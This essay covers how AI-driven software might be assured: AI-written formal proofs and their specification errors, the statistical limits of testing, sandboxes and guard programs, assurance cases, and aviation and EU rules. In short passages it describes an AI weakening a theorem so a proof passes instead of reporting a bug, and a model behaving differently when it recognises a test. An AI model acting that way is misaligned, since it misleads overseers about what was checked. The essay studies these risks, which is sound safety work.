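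Google DeepMind applied AI to a stronger kind of property. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the length as 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

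### Mistakes that a proof checker cannot catch

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard parts are describing the real program accurately and stating the theorem that people actually want. In one of their examples, researchers asked an AI to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI wrote the statement for whole numbers x only. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the AI's version is a valid theorem.

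Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal statements passed the language's checks 89.5 per cent of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5 per cent. In another test, models of real software written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the actual code. An AI rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken a theorem instead of reporting a bug.

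Working directly on machine code, as Anthropic and Leip did, avoids errors from first rewriting the program in another language. Keles (2026) replies in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the trusted base is still huge, since it includes models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When a proof took years, experts examined the few that existed, and other teams built on them. Now that an AI can write a proof in an afternoon, there are too many for each to get that much attention.

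Bugs in the trusted base do occur. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified version of zlib with random data revealed a memory error in the unverified software that runs Lean programs.

Some teams therefore have people control what is to be proved while AI writes the proofs. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents proved 22 theorems about parts of another compression library over 1,595 sessions, but only people could approve changes to the models and specifications.

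### Running a network correctly

Suppose that engineers extend these methods to the whole system that runs a language model, from the chip to the program that multiplies the tables of weights. They prove that

for all weights W and all prompts x, the system returns F(W, x),

where F is an exact definition of the network's arithmetic, including rounding and the order of additions. This would be a great achievement. None of the software projects above covers a GPU, its driver or the libraries that run large networks.

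But the theorem would not show whether the answers are acceptable. It holds for all weights, so it is true both of a model that refuses to help someone make a virus and of one that gives full instructions. A proof about an ordinary program's code can show that the program behaves correctly, because the code determines the behaviour. But most of what people care about in a language model is in the weights, which the program treats as data.

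The theorem would still be useful, because any property of F that someone separately proved for one set of weights would then hold of the real system, as long as the hardware worked. At present, rounding and software bugs can make a property proved of F fail in the real system. Verified software can also restrict an AI even if nothing is known about its weights. The seL4 kernel has been proved to stop any program running on it from changing another program's data without permission, and this would include an AI agent. If the agent has permission to write only in one project folder, it cannot write anywhere else, whatever text the network produces. It can still ruin every file in that folder, or send false information to customers if it has permission to use email.

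### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which is encouraging for those who think proofs can set limits on systems that nobody can predict. In 2023, AI-written proofs too long for people to read were still a forecast, but AI now writes them for real software, and ARIA's programme is building tools to produce many more. The successes so far involve conventional code with short, exact specifications. They make it more plausible that people can build secure containers for AI, but they are weak evidence that anyone can prove what a large network will output.

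The theorems behind the case for impossibility are unaffected, since they never ruled out proofs about particular programs. But the practical claim that proofs about useful programs will seldom be feasible is now harder to defend. Programmers wrote these 123 libraries without any thought of proof, and Claude could still prove that many of their entry points never crash. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude could not prove. In those cases, the program may have a bug, or a proof may exist but be hard to find.

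Dickson, who expects assurance to stay partial, predicted that AI would help with proofs but would not soon help with modelling. The evidence from 2026 fits the first prediction well but the second only in part, because AI agents also found a real error in a processor specification. The scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge whether a statement means what it should. If an AI produced 1,000 theorems a day and each took an hour to review, reviewing them all would take 125 experts working eight hours a day.

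## How can a system be certified without exhaustive analysis?

Aviation authorities certify airliners even though nobody has analysed every state their computers can reach. They accept a system when there is good enough evidence that it will rarely cause serious harm in its intended use. This evidence comes from tests, proofs about particular components, and limits that hold whatever the system does.

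### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system fails each trial independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore give 3/n as an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of one in a thousand. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

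The same formula works for hours of operation. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Showing this by tests alone takes

3 / 10^-9 = 3 × 10^9

failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. The target may look excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an aircraft has many critical systems. If just one of them fails at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

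They also calculate what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about a system, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10 is 99 per cent. The chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent.

In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one unit fail. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

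Fixing each fault as it appears does not avoid the problem. Frequent faults show up first, so later repairs improve the system less and less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network may change its output for any input, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials restarts with each new version.

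### More copies, prior evidence and lower targets

Testers can run many copies of a system at once, and regulators can accept a less demanding target. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Target (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
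| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |
| 10^-12 | 3 trillion | 340 million years | 34,000 years |

Copies of a program are much cheaper than copies of an aircraft. A million copies in simulation would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. But they note that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the program that judges the results is always right. If that program misses nine failures in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. Short runs also cannot reveal faults that build up over time, so running 10,000 units for 18 minutes is a poor substitute for running one for four months.

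*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aircraft makers combine testing with an examination of the design that is close enough to make them confident it has few faults or none. If they are 95 per cent sure that it has none, n hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. They can also justify the full 10^9 hours in stages. In the first year, when few units are in service, they may need confidence in only 10^5 hours, which takes 10^4 hours of testing. That year's experience then helps to justify the next year with a larger fleet.

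Most of this confidence comes from examining the design. If engineers are 95 per cent sure that a program has no faults, then before any test they are at least 95 per cent sure that it will never fail because of a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands neural networks well enough to justify such a belief about them. A proof about a network can help, but only for the property it covers.

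A good record with earlier products is also weak evidence. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes.

Lower targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk because human surgeons make many mistakes. They would rather authorities openly accept a higher risk than overstate the technical evidence to meet a target it cannot support. But the public may not accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even 320 deaths a year in Germany, where about 3,200 people die in traffic annually.

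### When use differs from the tests

The failure rate in the tests, p, is the sum of q(x) over all inputs x on which the system fails, where q(x) is the probability of input x in the tests. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k × p, so the bound becomes 3k/n.

A bound on the failure rate can be useless if some prompts become much more common in use than they were in testing. Suppose a language model passes three million test prompts, which gives a bound of one failure in a million. The model always fails on questions about a certain chemical, but these make up one test prompt in ten million, so there is a 74 per cent chance that the test includes none of them. After an accident involving the chemical, one prompt in 100 is about it. The same model now fails 10,000 times as often as the bound allows.

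Physical conditions can change in the same way. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car validated under certain assumptions about its surroundings and sensors. If visibility worsens on the road, the car has to detect the change and determine what it means for safe driving.

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Someone who finds one prompt that makes the model fail can send it every time, so the failure rate for that user is 100 per cent. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the rule. BEAVER's bounds do not depend on sampling, but each covers only one prompt, so an attacker can use a different one.

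### Limits imposed from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. These systems can limit some of the AI's effects even if nobody has analysed the AI itself.

| Limit | What it bounds | Harm that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions, such as bank transfers of up to £100 a day in total | The AI's own transfers | Bad advice that persuades a customer to send £10,000 |
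| Sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection | Direct contact with other computers | Harmful code that a person copies out and runs |
| Time limit | How long the program can run | A quick action, such as publishing a password |
| The Linux kernel's eBPF checker | The memory a small program can reach and the steps it can take | A program that discards a hospital's network traffic |
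| Simplex design, in which a simple verified controller can take over | Physical quantities, such as position or pressure | A robot that blocks a fire exit inside its permitted area |
| Physical interlock, such as a door switch that cuts off a radiotherapy beam | Radiation while the door is open | A beam aimed at the wrong organ |

These bounds hold only if the limit itself works. A sandbox can have a bug, and a door switch can jam.

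The eBPF checker applies a limit to programs before they run. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in one could crash the computer, so the kernel's checker follows the possible paths through the code and tracks the range of values each number can have.

Suppose a program reads a number between 0 and 255 from a network message and uses it to select an entry in a table with 64 entries. The checker rejects this program because the number may be too large. If the programmer adds an instruction to stop whenever the number is above 63, only numbers from 0 to 63 can reach the table, and the checker accepts the program. It also rejects programs if it cannot prove that they finish, or if checking them would mean examining more than a million instructions. Like Pérez-Acle's checkers, it accepts only some of the safe programs, and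 it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them. Researchers have found bugs in the checker that let unsafe programs through, so many Linux systems allow only administrators to load eBPF programs.

The Simplex design works while the system is running. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to try out new control software safely, with a simple backup ready to take over, as in the design Ammann describes.

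Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot that must not cross a line on the floor. The robot's top speed is 2 metres a second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres a second every second. It therefore needs at most

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. A guard program measures the distance to the line ten times a second and brakes if the distance is below 1.2 metres. The robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between measurements. If it starts at least 1.2 metres from the line, it is therefore always at least 1 metre away when it begins to brake, and it stops in time. The argument does not mention the AI, which could be a network of any size.

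Such a guard needs reliable measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a region. An ordinary navigation system can supply the aircraft's position. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes another neural network. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A verified guard relying on those predictions would have had the same problem.

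A guard can use simpler sensors, but then it covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at intersections. Sometimes it is easier to change the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic.

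Another option is to use two recognition systems that different teams have developed. If each fails on one picture in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one picture in 100 million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose that all the failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of pictures. Each system then fails on one hard picture in 100. Even if their failures on hard pictures are independent, both fail on

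0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6

of all pictures, which is 100 times as many as the simple calculation suggests.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Developers can combine proofs, test results and assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The main claim has to be explicit because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes, no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

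For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it crosses the line less than once in a million hours. The table gives an invented case for this claim.

| Claim | Support | Limit on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The guard program brakes whenever the measured distance is below 1.2 metres | Machine-checked proof | 0, if the processor works |
| The processor runs the program correctly | 300 million failure-free hours on many machines | 10^-8 |
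| The measured distance is correct | 30 million failure-free hours on many robots | 10^-7 |
| **The brakes work as specified (weakest link)** | 3,000 failure-free hours | 10^-3 |
| The floor is dry | Assumption | Unknown |

The robot can cross the line only if at least one of these claims is false. On a dry floor, the limit for the whole system is therefore the sum of the individual limits:

0 + 10^-8 + 10^-7 + 10^-3 ≈ 10^-3.

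This is 1,000 times too high, so the case does not support the main claim. A better proof about the guard program would not help, but the developers could test the brakes for 3 million hours, which would take 1,000 robots about four months, or add a second brake and show that the two rarely fail together.

The limit of 10^-3 means only that the tests so far cannot rule out a rate of one brake failure per 1,000 hours. Each test result gives only 95 per cent confidence in its limit, so the confidence that all three limits hold may be as low as 85 per cent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that some doubt about such claims is inevitable and that expert judgement will therefore remain important.

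The assumption about the floor could be the weakest part of the case, since nobody has measured how often spills happen. In a case about an AI that gives advice, the definition of harm is likely to be at least as weak, because any definition that a program can check leaves something out. Even a case with strong evidence for every component can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many serious accidents happen when components that all work as specified interact unexpectedly.

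Operators can keep checking the case after the system enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe indicators that give a warning before anyone is hurt, such as how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the robot, the operator could count how often the guard has to brake. If it brakes much more often than the developers predicted, they have misunderstood something about the AI or its surroundings and should revise the case.

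### What authorities accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations without a human user present.

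In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends requiring evidence in proportion to the risk. Applicants should show that a system does its job safely within a declared range of conditions, and should monitor it in use. EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI that writes proofs for a trusted checker could qualify if people also check what the proofs are about.

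Aviation standards divide components into five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A and B. At lower levels, applicants must give quantitative bounds on how well their results carry over to new data. If they change the hardware or software that runs the network, they must analyse the effects, so an approval does not automatically cover a deployed network that rounds differently.

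Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain why code coverage, a traditional measure of how much of a program's code its tests have exercised, is of little use for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual applications. It agreed on a method for approving a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

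The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. According to their presentation of an earlier draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learned from labelled examples and do not change in use, and only up to level C. Most chatbots would fall outside this scope because their developers also train them by reinforcement learning. The presentation treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds with an accepted rate of error.

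The EU's AI Act applies to many other industries and imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or form part of a medical device. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. These requirements are therefore based on the assumption that some errors will remain.

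Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For most uses in the first group, providers assess their own systems, so no authority has to certify them first.

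None of these rules requires exhaustive analysis. They do allow proofs, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods EASA is exploring. But evidence that a developer followed a recommended process does not show how rarely the finished system will fail. Littlewood and Strigini criticised older software standards for this reason in 2011. They also complained that nobody was collecting data on how well the recommended methods worked, including how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.
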